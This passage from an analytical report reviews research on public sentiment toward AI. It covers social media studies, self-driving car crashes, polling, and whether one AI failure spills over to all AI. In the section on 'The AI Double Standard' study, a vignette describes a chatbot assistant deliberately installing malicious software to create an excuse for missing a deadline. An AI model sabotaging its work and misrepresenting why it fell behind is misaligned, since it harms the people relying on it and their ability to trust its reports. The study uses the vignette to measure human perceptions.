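The researchers also treated reposts differently. Wass and colleagues removed duplicates, which cut their collection from 786,750 posts to 394,533. Li and colleagues kept them, and 73% of their 112,046 posts were reposts. Counting reposts mixes how many messages people write with how often they share them, because one message reposted 5,000 times has the same weight as 5,000 messages that nobody reposts.

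A single month made the overall result strongly negative. Of the 50,679 posts that Li and colleagues classed as negative, 35,078 date from September 2024. Without that month, the conversation would be mildly favourable, with 30% of posts positive and 24% negative.

The most frequent words that month included "copyrighted", "plagiarize" and "championing". "Championing" is unusual enough to suggest that many people were reposting the same few messages.

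The surge shows that criticism of AI can spread widely, but not that it usually spreads further than praise. To test that, Li and colleagues would have to compare the number of reposts per original message for negative and positive posts, but they report reposts only for the whole collection.

### Who is talking

Average sentiment can fall even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose 40% of programmers' tweets about a chatbot are positive, but only 10% of writers' tweets are. In the first week, programmers post 900 tweets and writers post 100, so 37% of the tweets are positive. A month later, programmers still post 900 tweets a week but writers also post 900, and the positive share drops to 25%.

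Rauchfleisch and colleagues think something like this happened after ChatGPT's launch. They analysed 3.8 million tweets by 1.6 million people, whose occupations and countries they identified from their profiles. People whose jobs required more programming skill joined the conversation earlier, while those whose jobs required more writing skill joined later and were less likely to be positive. In December 2022, for example, many writers, editors and art directors responded angrily to a user who described using ChatGPT and other AI tools to publish a children's book.

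The researchers conclude that the conversation became more negative because more sceptical people joined, not because early enthusiasts became disillusioned. Their evidence is stronger for the first claim than for the second. People who joined later were less positive on average, but the researchers gave each person a single average score, which can't show whether that person's view changed. People in the sample also posted only about 2.4 tweets each, so there was little chance of observing such a change.

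Still, the result is a reason not to treat increasingly negative posts as evidence that bad news is persuading people. Discussion of AI will probably become more negative as it spreads from programmers to the rest of the public. Opinion polls avoid this problem if they survey a similar cross-section of people each time.

### Three to one on TikTok and YouTube

*Memes > Doom*, a 2026 analysis on the newsletter site Substack, reports that content that embraces AI beats content that opposes it by three to one. The researchers collected about 25,000 TikTok and YouTube videos from 2026, transcribed them, and used language models to sort them by topic and into "adopters" and "resisters".

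It isn't clear whether the ratio compares the number of videos or their views, which could give very different answers. The researchers write that adopting videos "outnumber" resisting ones, which suggests that they counted videos, but they also write that they weighted every topic by views.

The videos had over 2 billion views in total, or about 80,000 each on average. The researchers don't give separate averages for adopters' and resisters' videos, so readers can't tell which kind got more views per video.

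The ratio also depends on the keywords the researchers used to find videos, which were related to positive or negative sentiment about AI. A list with more enthusiastic keywords than critical ones would have turned up more enthusiastic videos. A video that uses AI without expressing an opinion about it might not have turned up.

"Adopter" is a broad category. Its largest topic, at 43%, is AI memes and effects, such as clips of dancing pandas. Someone who makes such a clip may have no view on whether AI is good for society. If the three-to-one ratio describes reach, leaving out memes and effects would reduce it to about 1.7 to one.

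Very little of the adopting content resembles good news about AI. Scientific breakthroughs account for only 1% of it, and most of the rest shows people using AI to find jobs, manage their money or make things. Among resisting videos, 19% are about deepfakes and misinformation, and many of those are news reports. If the overall three-to-one ratio of adopting to resisting videos describes reach, videos about deepfakes and misinformation still had several times the reach of videos about breakthroughs.

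Views don't measure what the audience thought, either. One reader commented that a video with 2 million views could count towards the adopters' total even if its comment section was full of people calling it "AI slop". The platform may also have played the video to people who never chose to watch it.

### Engagement with individual posts

Testing whether people share bad news more readily requires tracking what happens to individual posts. Cohen, Khavkin and colleagues (2024) came close to doing this in *ChatGPT in the public eye*. They collected 368,359 tweets about ChatGPT from February to June 2023, recorded each one's views, likes, replies and retweets, and used software to classify it as positive, negative or neutral.

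However, their comparison of engagement is between two kinds of negative tweet. One, which they call "Ethics", covers familiar complaints about AI such as bias and lack of accountability. The other, "Concerns", covers problems more specific to ChatGPT, such as invented citations, along with broader fears about human originality. Ethics tweets typically got more engagement, and in late May 2023 their median engagement was 1.5 times that of Concerns tweets.

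This difference might be due to who wrote the tweets. Among the tweets with the most engagement, academics and media commentators wrote many of those about ethics, while creative professionals and members of the public wrote many of those about concerns. A professor with a large following could get more engagement than a student with the same complaint.

The sample also makes it hard to judge how negative the conversation was. The researchers searched for tweets containing evaluative words such as "great", "impressed", "fake", "bad" and "dangerous", so a longer list of critical words would have found more criticism. They then discarded duplicates and tweets with no engagement, which left 178,416 tweets. As in Ferrara and Yang's study, leaving out unsuccessful tweets could distort a comparison of averages.

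Even so, Cohen and colleagues' original data could provide a first estimate of how readily people shared negative and positive tweets. Someone would need to add back the tweets with no engagement, then divide retweets by views for each group.

Ng and Chow (2024), in *Powerful tool or too powerful?*, looked for the subjects that got the most engagement in about 4 million early tweets about ChatGPT. According to PsyPost's *AI revolution or ethical dilemma?*, they found 23 peaks in activity and analysed the 100 tweets with the most engagement from those periods. This can show what high-engagement tweets were about, but not whether their tone caused the engagement.

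Suppose 60 of the top 100 tweets were negative. If 60% of all tweets were negative, negative tweets were no more likely than others to reach the top 100. If only 20% were, negative tweets were six times as likely. To tell these cases apart, researchers would also need to look at tweets that didn't reach the top 100.

Simple averages can also mislead, because a tiny number of tweets get most of the attention. *ChatGPT in education* covers 16.7 million tweets about ChatGPT and related conversations from the chatbot's first two months. The average tweet got 4.6 likes, but at least half got none, and one got 176,848. Adding that one tweet to 10,000 average tweets would raise their average from 4.6 to about 22 likes. A comparison of average likes could therefore favour good or bad news because of a single tweet.

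### Supporters and opponents on Bluesky

Huynh, Tian and Rodríguez (2026), in *Group Dynamics of Engagement with AI Topics on Bluesky*, studied how talk about AI spreads on the social network Bluesky. They used public lists of accounts to identify 349 users in pro-AI activist circles and 588 in anti-AI ones. They tracked who mentioned DeepSeek around 27 January 2025, when its app had overtaken ChatGPT in Apple's US App Store and the chip company Nvidia lost roughly $590 billion in market value in a day.

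In the model, people start posting either because they react directly to the news or because they follow someone who is already discussing it. On the day of the event, the rate of direct reaction rose to about 110 times its usual level among both supporters and opponents of AI.

The groups then diverged. Huynh and colleagues estimated a reproduction number for each group, which is roughly how many people each active person prompts to start posting while most of the group hasn't yet joined in. At the peak of the discussion, it was 1.81 among supporters and 1.08 among opponents. If these values held for five steps, one supporter's post would lead to about 19 new people posting at the fifth step, compared with about 1.5 for an opponent's post.

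Opponents' talk therefore tended not to grow much through their own network. About half of the gap arose because the supporters' network was better connected for this kind of spread, and the rest because supporters were more likely to join in when people they followed were posting.

The model may exaggerate the difference, though. It includes the extra effect of the news for only 24 hours, but discussion among supporters peaked 2.9 days after the event. If supporters were still reading new articles about DeepSeek by then, the model would have attributed some of their posts to the influence of other users.

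More importantly, the researchers compared groups of people rather than good and bad messages. DeepSeek's success was good news for people who wanted cheap AI and bad news for Nvidia's shareholders, and members of either group could have posted about both. The study shows that conversation among opponents of AI isn't always the more contagious, but it covers one event and doesn't measure how far negative messages spread.

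### A fairer test

No published study seems to compare how often people share reports of AI incidents with how often they share similar reports of AI successes. Richards and colleagues have counts of the reports about each incident, but not of how often people shared those reports.

Researchers could answer the question by comparing how often people share bad and good stories about AI, using pairs that are equally surprising and serious and that the same outlet published at about the same time. For example, a newspaper might report that a hospital's software sent home a patient who was having a heart attack, and a few days later that similar software detected a heart attack a nurse had missed. Using the same outlet keeps the readership similar, and using stories from the same week stops changes in public interest in AI from affecting the comparison.

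People who didn't know how often each story had been shared would then rate how surprising it was and how much harm or benefit it described. Researchers would keep only pairs with similar ratings.

The main measure would be the share rate, counted here as shares per view of the headline. It combines two decisions that researchers should record separately:

shares per view = (share of viewers who open the story) × (share of those readers who pass it on)

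Suppose 3% of people who see the bad headline open the story and 4% of those readers share it, while 2% open the good story and 6% of those readers share it. Both stories get 12 shares per 10,000 views. The bad story attracts more readers, but people who read the good one are more willing to pass it on. A study that counted only shares would find no difference and miss both effects. (This assumes that people open a story before they share it, so researchers would have to count shares by people who read only the headline separately.)

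The test also needs pairs of stories unrelated to AI, such as one in which a new blood test misses a heart attack and one in which it detects the heart attack. Without them, researchers couldn't tell whether people treat bad news about AI differently from other bad news. Existing results are too inconsistent to serve as a baseline. Watson and colleagues found a large advantage for negative articles, but *Negative news posts are less prevalent and generate lower user engagement* (2025) reports that negative posts in six countries received fewer reactions and comments, with no overall difference in shares.

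With invented numbers, the results might look like this:

| | Shares per 10,000 views, bad story | Shares per 10,000 views, good story | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI pairs | 15 | 10 | 1.5 |
| Other pairs | 12 | 10 | 1.2 |

People share bad news about AI 50% more readily than good news about AI here, but on other topics they also share bad news 20% more readily than good. Dividing 1.5 by 1.2 gives 1.25, so the ratio of bad-news sharing to good-news sharing is 25% higher for AI than for other topics. If both ratios were 1.5, bad news about AI would still spread more easily than good news, but the difference would be the same for other topics. If both were 1, any excess of bad AI news would have to come from what people publish or what platforms show.

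Researchers should calculate the ratio for each pair and average the logarithms of the ratios, so that one viral story can't decide the result:

extra effect for AI = average of ln(bad rate / good rate) for AI pairs − average of ln(bad rate / good rate) for other pairs

In the example, this is ln 1.5 − ln 1.2, or about 0.22, which converts back to a ratio of 1.25. Each story would need enough views to get at least a few shares, because the logarithm of zero is undefined.

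The number of pairs a study needs depends on how much the ratios vary. If their logarithms had a standard deviation of 1, a study would need about 48 AI pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting a true ratio of 1.5 at the usual 5% significance level. To have the same chance of detecting that the effect was 25% larger for AI than for other news, it would need about 315 pairs of each kind, or 1,260 stories in total. A small study might therefore show that bad AI news is shared more than good AI news, but be unable to show that the difference is larger for AI than for other news.

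Finding the stories would be laborious but possible. Piper and Pearman have released their articles' sentiment labels, and their collection includes articles that aren't about AI. *GenAI GDELT framing* (Couaran, Pathania and Nair, 2026) offers a much larger dataset of 1.1 million articles from November 2022 to June 2026, but it is limited to articles that mention both generative AI and some aspect of governance, such as policy. That filter would include a scandal that prompts calls for regulation but leave out many ordinary successes. Researchers would also need figures for views and shares, which outlets and platforms would probably have to supply.

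Even carefully matched stories can reach different people. A platform might show the story about the heart attack the software missed to people who already distrust AI and would gladly share it, and show the story about the one it caught to people who rarely share anything. A news app could solve this by randomly choosing which users see each story. Researchers could also read the comments people add when they share, to separate mockery from endorsement.

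## What happened to public sentiment after self-driving car crashes?

Nobody has run a test like this on news about self-driving cars, but these cars have the longest record of public reaction to AI failures. It includes ten years of tweets, almost as many years of opinion polls and, more recently, ride counts. Fatal crashes have exact dates, so researchers can compare what people wrote before and after.

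On 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car belonging to Uber hit and killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Five days later, the driver of a Tesla Model X died in a crash while using Autopilot, a system that steers and controls speed but relies on the driver to supervise it. *Effects of the autonomous vehicle crashes on public perception of the technology* (Penmetsa, Sheinidashtegol and colleagues, 2021) compared more than 1.7 million tweets from the 15 days before and after these crashes. Among tweets about self-driving technology, the negative share rose from 14% to 46%.

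Tweets about Uber changed less. The negative share rose from 19% to 30%, and the positive share fell from 27% to 23%. This may be because people also tweet about Uber's fares and late drivers, which a crash doesn't affect.

The negative share of tweets could have jumped from 14% to 46% in two weeks without a third of the public turning against self-driving cars. Suppose people normally post 1,000 tweets about the technology, 140 of them negative. After the crashes they post the same 1,000, plus another 940 tweets about the deaths, 80% of them negative. The negative share is now 46%, although nobody who was tweeting before has changed their mind.

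### Ten years of tweets

A 15-day window is too short to show whether the change lasted. Sauvayre, Gable and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Autonomous Vehicle Accidents on Public Sentiment*, followed English-language tweets about self-driving cars from 2012 to 2021. They collected 6.77 million, removed duplicates, bots and tweets with links, and kept only those with at least one word from a list of emotional words. That left about 509,000, or 7.5% of those collected, so the results describe emotional tweets rather than all tweets about the cars.

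Two people labelled about 1,200 of these tweets by hand, and the researchers trained a language model on the labels to classify the rest. The model classified 69% of the test tweets correctly. It labelled 41% of the decade's tweets as negative, 33% as positive and 27% as neutral.

Each positive tweet scored 1, each neutral tweet 0 and each negative tweet −1. The average score is therefore the positive share minus the negative share, and a score of 0.124 means that positive tweets led by 12.4 percentage points. The researchers divided the decade into four periods:

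| Period | Average score | Change | Event the researchers link to the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| From January 2012 | 0.124 | | |
| From about May 2014 | 0.024 | −0.100 | Google announces a plan to put 200 self-driving cars on the road |
| From June 2016 | −0.062 | −0.086 | First death of a driver using Tesla's Autopilot |
| From March 2018 | −0.147 | −0.085 | Uber test car kills a pedestrian |

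Sauvayre and colleagues conclude that the Tesla death had the biggest impact, because the sentiment score fell by 358% after it, compared with 81% after Google's announcement and 137% after the Uber death. But each percentage is relative to the previous score, which was only 0.024 before the Tesla death, so even a small fall would be a large percentage. In points, the largest fall was the one after Google's announcement, which began two years before the Tesla death and accounts for 37% of the total decline.

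Something other than deaths must therefore have made the conversation less positive. Different people may have joined in, as Rauchfleisch and colleagues think happened with ChatGPT. The number of tweets in the study rose from about 2,100 a month before June 2016 to about 5,900 a month afterwards. Google's plan may also have made people think about sharing a road with these cars rather than about a distant invention.

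The subject of the tweets also changed, from mostly Google in the early years to mostly Tesla later. Tweets that mentioned Google averaged 0.02, while those that mentioned Tesla averaged −0.18. With these scores, a shift from 70% Google and 30% Tesla to the reverse would lower the overall average from −0.04 to −0.12, even if people's views of both companies stayed the same. The change of subject can't be the whole explanation, though, because the average for tweets containing the word "technology" also fell, from 0.07 to −0.09.

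The software's errors are another concern. Sauvayre and colleagues treat them as noise, which is reasonable if they go equally in both directions. But if the software tended to read neutral reports of a death as negative, it would exaggerate the decline. The average scores before and after June 2016 differ by 0.167, so misreading an extra 17% of the later tweets as negative instead of neutral would produce the whole gap. That many errors in one direction seems unlikely, but a smaller bias could easily account for part of it.

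### The Tesla crash and the news of it

To find when sentiment turned negative, the researchers used an algorithm that splits a series of scores at the date where the two sides differ most, then repeats this on each side. The resulting date was 23 June 2016. The researchers attribute the change to the fatal Tesla crash in Florida on 7 May.

Hardly anyone knew about the crash in May. According to NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems*, even the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, learned of the circumstances only after the road safety regulator opened an investigation on 28 June. Tesla disclosed the death in a blog post on 30 June, which WRAL TechWire reprinted in full. Scientific American's *What the First Driverless Car Fatality Means for Self-Driving Tech* also dates the announcement of the investigation to that week.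 The public therefore heard about the death a week after the turning point it supposedly caused.

A week isn't much in a ten-year record, and an algorithm working with noisy scores could easily date the change a few days early, so the news of the crash may still be the cause. But something else could have started the decline in June, with the news then adding to it. Daily scores for the weeks before and after 30 June would help to distinguish these two explanations.

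The delay also separates the crash from the news of it, which usually come almost together. The public could not react for 54 days because it did not know that a man had died while using Autopilot. If the crash changed public sentiment, it did so entirely through reports.

The car in those reports had a driver-assistance system and could not drive itself. The NTSB concluded that the truck driver had failed to give way and that the Tesla's driver had relied too much on the automation. People still counted the crash against self-driving cars in general.

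Less serious crashes had little effect on the tweets. Sauvayre and colleagues mention 11 minor accidents in November 2015 and a Google car that hit a bus in February 2016, neither of which had an effect comparable to that of the fatal crashes. This is evidence against the idea that any bad news about the technology worsens public opinion. But the fatal crashes were also the ones covered widely by newspapers such as the Guardian and the New York Times, so we can't tell whether they mattered because they were more serious or because they got more coverage.

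### Did the effect last?

By contrast, Jefferson and McDonald (2019), in *The autonomous vehicle social network*, found that positive and negative sentiment both fell after another Tesla Autopilot crash. Their study covered 11,164 tweets over six days, according to Sauvayre and colleagues, whose own study was much larger. But it shows a weakness in using a single score. If the positive share of tweets falls from 30% to 20% and the negative share from 25% to 20%, the score drops from 0.05 to 0, which looks like growing hostility even though a smaller share of tweets is negative.

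Other research suggests that the effect of a crash wears off. Sauvayre and colleagues cite a study by Wicki that found a temporary effect, and contrast it with the persistent decline in their own data. In *YouTube AV 50K*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2018) scored the sentiment of 19,126 comments on YouTube videos about self-driving cars. The scores peaked in February 2018, dropped sharply in March, when the Uber car killed the pedestrian, and had risen again by the time they wrote the paper later that year.

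These results may not conflict, because repeated short-lived reactions can look like one lasting change. Suppose each crash lowers the average score by 0.3 for a month, and the score then recovers completely. One crash a year lowers the yearly average by 0.025, and six crashes in separate months lower it by 0.15. Sauvayre and colleagues' last period runs from March 2018 to the end of 2021, so its average could be low because people never forgave the Uber death or because they kept hearing about new crashes. Only the first explanation would resemble hysteresis, because under the second, opinion would recover if the crashes stopped.

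The timing was different in China. *Attention and attitudes of Chinese social media users towards autonomous vehicles* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) analysed 616,355 Weibo posts from 2015 to 2023. Attitudes were positive overall, and negative posts, mostly about safety and reliability, did not begin to rise markedly until 2020. The lack of a similar rise in 2016 or 2018 suggests that the famous deaths in those years did not turn people everywhere against the technology. People may respond mainly to crashes in their own country, or to cars that they might soon meet on the road.

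### What newspapers published

Sauvayre and colleagues argue that the mainstream media amplified the reaction, but they didn't measure coverage. For *Undifferentiated optimism and scandalized accidents*, Jelinski, Etzrodt and Engesser measured it in Germany, examining all 359 articles with more than a passing mention of autonomous driving in five leading newspapers and news sites between May 2017 and October 2018.

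About 74% of the coverage was neutral in tone, and the rest was more often positive than negative. About 59% of articles mentioned at least one opportunity from the technology, while 35% mentioned a risk. Most headlines were also neutral, but the rest tended to be negative, so people who read only the headlines got a worse impression than people who read the articles.

Newspapers covered autonomous driving more negatively than usual in the 14 days after a crash, especially in headlines. The shift was fairly modest. On a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association), the association between a recent crash and tone was 0.23 for headlines and 0.15 for whole articles. The number of articles also rose in September 2017, January 2018 and March 2018, which the researchers think was probably due to crashes in those months.

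Articles published just after a crash contained about the same mix of optimistic and pessimistic points as articles from quieter weeks, but there were more of them and their headlines were harsher. The harsher headlines could affect acceptance. Jelinski and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who saw negative headlines were less willing to ride in a self-driving car than people who saw positive ones.

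### Hearing about a crash and thinking less of a company

These studies don't show that people share bad news about self-driving cars more readily than good news. Penmetsa and colleagues report the tone of tweets. Sauvayre and colleagues don't compare retweets of negative and positive tweets and, like Ferrara and Yang, they left out tweets with links. Jefferson and McDonald looked at retweets and found that a small group of accounts wrote most of the tweets but rarely got retweeted. A surge in negative tweets can therefore come from a few prolific accounts with little reach.

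Surveys can follow a crash story further, from hearing about it to judging the company. In April 2021, after another crash raised questions about Autopilot, the polling company YouGov recorded these changes in Americans' views of Tesla over eight days:

| Measure | 18 April | 26 April |
|---|---|---|
| Attention: have heard something about Tesla | 20.0 | 29.4 |
| Buzz: whether what they heard was good or bad | 9.8 | −2.6 |
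| Word of mouth: have discussed Tesla with friends or family | 12.1 | 16.2 |
| Impression: positive or negative feeling about Tesla | 14.2 | 8.8 |
| Reputation: would be proud or embarrassed to work there | 18.6 | 17.9 |

YouGov's score for whether people had heard good or bad things about Tesla fell sharply, by 12.4 points. Their impression of the company fell by less than half as much, and Tesla's reputation as an employer fell by only 0.7 points. The news also got people talking, though YouGov didn't compare that week with one in which Tesla had equally prominent good news.

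### Fear in the polls

AAA, an American motoring organisation, regularly asks drivers whether they would be afraid to ride in a self-driving car. If the crashes caused lasting fear, these surveys should show it.

| AAA survey | Afraid | Event since the previous survey |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2017 | 78% | News of the first Autopilot death |
| December 2017 | 63% | |
| Spring 2018 | 73% | Uber and Tesla deaths |
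| Early 2019 | Over 70% | |
| 2021 | 54% | |
| 2022 | 55% | |
| 2023 | 68% | |
| 2024 | 66% | Cruise crash in San Francisco |
| 2025 | 61% | |

The first Autopilot death, which supposedly turned Twitter negative, made no visible difference to these answers. Gajanan (2017) reported in *Majority of Americans Fear Riding in Self-Driving Cars, Poll Finds* that the share of people who were afraid was 78% in early 2017, the same as a year earlier. Fear was already so common that it may have had little room to rise.

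The Uber death looks more important. The share of people afraid of self-driving cars had fallen to 63% by December 2017. After the crash it rose to 73%, according to Hawkins's *Self-driving car crashes put a dent in consumer trust, poll says*, and Korosec (2018) also reported the reversal in *Consumer Trust in Self-Driving Car Technology Has Made a Sudden U-Turn*. A year later it was still above 70%, according to Automotive Fleet's *Most Drivers Remain Fearful of Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), so the effect lasted longer than the YouTube comments suggest. But fear had dropped by 15 points during 2017 without any obvious cause, so the 10-point rise could be normal variation in the survey.

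By 2021 the figure had fallen to 54%, so any fear the deaths had caused didn't last in this series. Teslarati (2024) reported that the figure then jumped from 55% in 2022 to 68% in 2023. Automotive Fleet's *Survey Reveals Increasing Fear of Self-Driving Cars* reports that 22% of Americans expected systems with names like Autopilot to be able to drive without supervision. Because of that confusion, crashes involving driver assistance could easily affect people's views of fully self-driving cars.

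The 2017 and 2025 figures aren't fully comparable. *Americans Remain Wary of Self-Driving Cars* (Automotive Fleet, 2017) reported that 19% of drivers would trust a self-driving car and only 4% were unsure. In 2025, InsideEVs reported that 13% trusted one and 26% were unsure. Fear fell from 78% to 61%, but trust fell too, so it would be misleading to call the drop in fear a recovery in trust.

### Cruise and Waymo

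In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. California suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars three weeks later, and General Motors stopped funding the service in December 2024.

Cruise's ridership fell to zero because the state, and then its owner, ended the service, not because customers gradually left. A single incident can therefore end the use of an AI product without changing many people's minds, if it changes the minds of regulators.

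National opinion showed no obvious change after the crash. AAA published the jump to 68% in March 2023, seven months before the crash, and the next year's figure was slightly lower. The research company JD Power has an index that combines comfort with self-driving vehicles and interest in buying one. It was 37 out of 100 in 2023 and 39 in 2024, and was still 39 in April 2026, according to JD Power's *Confidence in Self-Driving Vehicles Remains Stalled* (2026).

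In San Francisco itself, support for driverless passenger services rose from 44% of voters in September 2023 to 67% in July 2025, while opposition fell from 51% to 29%, according to GrowSF's *Autonomous Vehicle Support* (2025). GrowSF is a local political group that favours the cars, but the shift is well beyond the 2025 poll's margin of error of 3.5 points. The most common reason supporters gave, cited by 30%, was that the cars drive more safely than people.

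The first of those polls came just before the Cruise crash, so it can't show how far support fell afterwards. GrowSF's summary, *Everybody loves Waymo* (2025), says that earlier incidents, particularly with Cruise, had added to local scepticism. If support dropped further in late 2023, it had more than recovered within two years.

A later poll by the San Francisco Chronicle, which Mass Transit republished in 2026, found that 42% of the city's registered voters considered self-driving cars a good thing, 18% reacted negatively and 39% had mixed feelings. This doesn't show that support fell from the earlier poll's 67%, because that poll didn't offer "mixed" as an answer. The later poll followed a run of embarrassing incidents at Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. Hundreds of its cars had stopped in intersections during power cuts, and it had recalled nearly 3,800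 vehicles after a flood swept one into a creek in Texas.

Waymo kept growing through all this. San Francisco's mayor opened Market Street, one of the city's main roads, to limited Waymo passenger service (City of San Francisco, *Mayor Lurie Announces Next Phase of Waymo Operations on Market Street*). By September 2026 the company was operating in 14 cities, and tens of thousands of people had signed up for access in the three newest (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*).

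Hubbard (2026) analysed ride counts from California's regulator in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. People took 1.53 million driverless Waymo rides in the state in September 2026, a record and 50% more than a year earlier. Weekly rides had fallen from about 315,000 in June to 288,000 in July and August, then rose to 357,000. The dip coincided with Waymo keeping its cars off freeways for more than two months, so it probably reflects the reduced service more than public opinion.

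### Why use can grow while opinion doesn't

Americans as a whole remain much less enthusiastic about self-driving cars than San Franciscans. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) found that comfort with fully automated robotaxis and trust in the highest levels of automation fell over those years, while comfort with automated trains rose. The report suggests that news of crashes and of robotaxis driving past stopped school buses may have contributed to the declines, but it didn't test this.

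Unlike the studies of tweets, that survey also includes answers from the same people at different times. Between 2019 or 2020 and 2024 or 2025, 316 drivers said at least twice how much automation they would want in their own car. About 35% came to prefer less and 23% more. Many of the changes were towards the middle of the scale, where the car steers and controls its speed but the driver stays in charge. So some people became more cautious, but others who had wanted no automation became more open to it.

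Robotaxis need so few customers that they can set records even in a country that is unenthusiastic about them. If each Waymo rider takes two rides a week, 357,000 weekly rides come from fewer than 180,000 people, which is under 0.5% of California's population. In a February 2026 Pew Research Center survey, only 5% of American adults said they had ever ridden in a driverless car, and 71% said they would be uncomfortable riding in one (Bishop, 2026, *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car*).

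People who have ridden in self-driving cars like them much more than people who haven't. In the Pew survey, 40% of riders said they would be very or extremely comfortable in one, compared with 5% of everyone else. J.D. Power found a similar gap in 2023, with an index of 67 among robotaxi riders and 37 among other people. Part of the difference must be because nervous people don't book robotaxis.

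J.D. Power avoided some of this problem in 2024 by looking at people who lived in cities with robotaxis but had never ridden in one. Their confidence was 34%, compared with 20% among non-riders in the general population. Seeing the cars every day may reassure people, although companies may have chosen cities where people were more open to the technology.

Even if riding in a robotaxi caused the whole difference in the Pew survey, national opinion would change slowly. About 7% of Americans are now very or extremely comfortable with the idea. For that share to reach 20%, about 43% of adults would need to have taken a ride, more than eight times as many as in early 2026. Until then, most people's opinions will depend largely on what they read and hear.

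*More Americans are open to robotaxis, but many still have concerns* (Broderick, 2026) reported in October that Americans may be warming to the cars. But YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* (2026) found that the public's impression of Waymo had worsened that year, even as consideration of its service rose at an increasing pace. Someone in Phoenix who has started taking Waymo to work can raise consideration, while someone who lives hundreds of miles from the nearest robotaxi and has only seen a video of one in a creek can worsen the overall impression.

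## Does one AI failure count against all AI?

A video of a Waymo car in a creek could damage only Waymo's reputation, or it could make people warier of every AI product. The second effect is called spillover, which happens when people apply their judgement of one AI system to other AI systems or to AI in general. The first fatal Autopilot crash seems to have made people warier of self-driving cars in general.

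Spillover could turn scattered incidents into a cascade. Suppose a lawyer will give up AI once three colleagues have done so. One colleague drops a chatbot that invented a court case, another drops a transcription tool that garbled a witness's name, and a third drops a search tool that missed a key document. The lawyer will keep using all three products if they are judged separately, because only one colleague has dropped each, but will stop using AI if the three colleagues all count as having given up on it.

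News of failures can add up in the same way. Suppose people stop using a product once they count three failures against it, and ten products each have two well-known failures a year. No product reaches three that year if people count each failure only against the product that failed, but every product reaches 20 if they count each failure fully against all ten. Even slight spillover would be enough to make people stop using all ten. Each product has 2 failures of its own and 18 elsewhere, so it reaches three if a failure elsewhere counts 1/18, or about 6%, as much as its own.

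### From Arkansas to Kentucky

In 2016, an algorithm in Arkansas cut the home care of Tammy Dobbs, a woman with cerebral palsy, from 56 hours a week to 32. In *Algorithmic Transference*, Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023) showed 205 people a news story about the cut. Some read that an algorithm had made the decision and others that a person had. They then rated how likely another algorithm, or another person, was to get such calculations wrong in Kentucky. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average rating was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person.

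The researchers found similar gaps in a nationally representative American sample and among people with a background in technology. In all, they ran 13 studies with 3,724 participants.

Everyone in these studies read about a failure, which makes the gap hard to interpret. If people already expect algorithms to make more mistakes than humans, they would rate the second algorithm worse even without spillover. In a later study, Longoni and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by telling participants that 35% to 40% of benefit calculations are wrong on average. The gap remained, but participants could still have believed that algorithms were worse than average.

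In another experiment, which gives better evidence, some participants also read that states hire different contractors, so their algorithms have very little in common. This lowered the rating for the second algorithm from 5.28 to 4.64, close to the 4.45 for a second person. If the higher rating came from a general dislike of algorithms, this information should not have lowered it. However, the text told participants almost outright not to generalise, and people might be less convinced by a company that said the same about its own product.

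The gap also disappeared when a person would make the final decision with an algorithm's help. The average rating was then 4.30, compared with 5.39 for an algorithm working alone and 4.60 for a person.

Spillover may affect what people are willing to do as well as what they expect. In one study, parents and expectant parents read about errors in Michigan's calculation of family benefits, then rated how likely they would be to apply for such benefits in their own state if they needed them. Higher scores meant they were less likely to apply, with 7 meaning unlikely. The average was 3.97 if their state used an algorithm and 2.93 if it used a person. These are stated intentions, and again nobody rated the algorithm without first reading about a failure.

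### From one assistant to all AI

*The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2025) did include a comparison without a failure. Participants read about an office assistant, either a chatbot or a human, whose department had an important deadline. In one version, the assistant deliberately installed malicious software to have an excuse for falling behind. In the other, it installed ordinary software and did its job. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely the assistant and the group it belonged to were to do various immoral things.

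About 720 people took part in Study 1 and 684 in Study 2. The table shows how much higher the ratings were after sabotage than after ordinary work:

| Assistant | Difference for the assistant | Difference for the group | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot (Study 1) | 1.90 | 1.19 | Chatbot assistants |
| Human (Study 1) | 2.63 | 0.82 | Human assistants |
| AI called Ezal (Study 2) | 2.79 | 1.10 | AIs in general |
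| Human called Ezal (Study 2) | 2.88 | 0.10 | Humans in general |

In Study 1, spillover occurred for both chatbots and humans, and the difference between them wasn't statistically significant. In Study 2, spillover persisted for AI but almost disappeared for humans.

We can't attribute that change to the name "Ezal", because Manoli and colleagues changed three things at once. They named the assistant, widened the group from assistants to all AIs or all humans, and asked everyone to rate both groups. Widening the group may explain much of the change by itself, since one assistant's dishonesty might be evidence about other assistants but is very weak evidence about billions of people.

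"Double standard" is also a strong term for this result. Even participants who read about an AI's sabotage thought AIs in general were less likely to behave badly (3.61) than participants who read about a human doing ordinary work thought humans in general were (4.05). The researchers suggest that people may have settled views about humanity but not yet about AI. If so, spillover should shrink as people get to know more AI systems.

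In Study 2, the difference for AIs in general was 39% of the difference for the AI assistant, well above the 6% in the earlier example. But a difference in ratings doesn't necessarily mean people would stop using AI. The researchers also didn't check whether the effect lasted for weeks or months. And their AI sabotaged its colleagues on purpose, whereas many AI incidents are mistakes.

They didn't test good behaviour either. If one AI's success also improved people's opinion of other AIs, spillover would magnify good news as well as bad, and its overall effect would depend on which kind people heard more of.

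### Why people generalise

Longoni and colleagues think people generalise because they see algorithms as all alike. In one study, participants rated how similar algorithms that calculate benefits are to each other at 5.60 out of 7, compared with 4.46 for people who do the same job. Statistically, this difference accounted for about 70% of the gap in expected errors. Knowledge of AI, measured with a 16-question quiz, made no difference.

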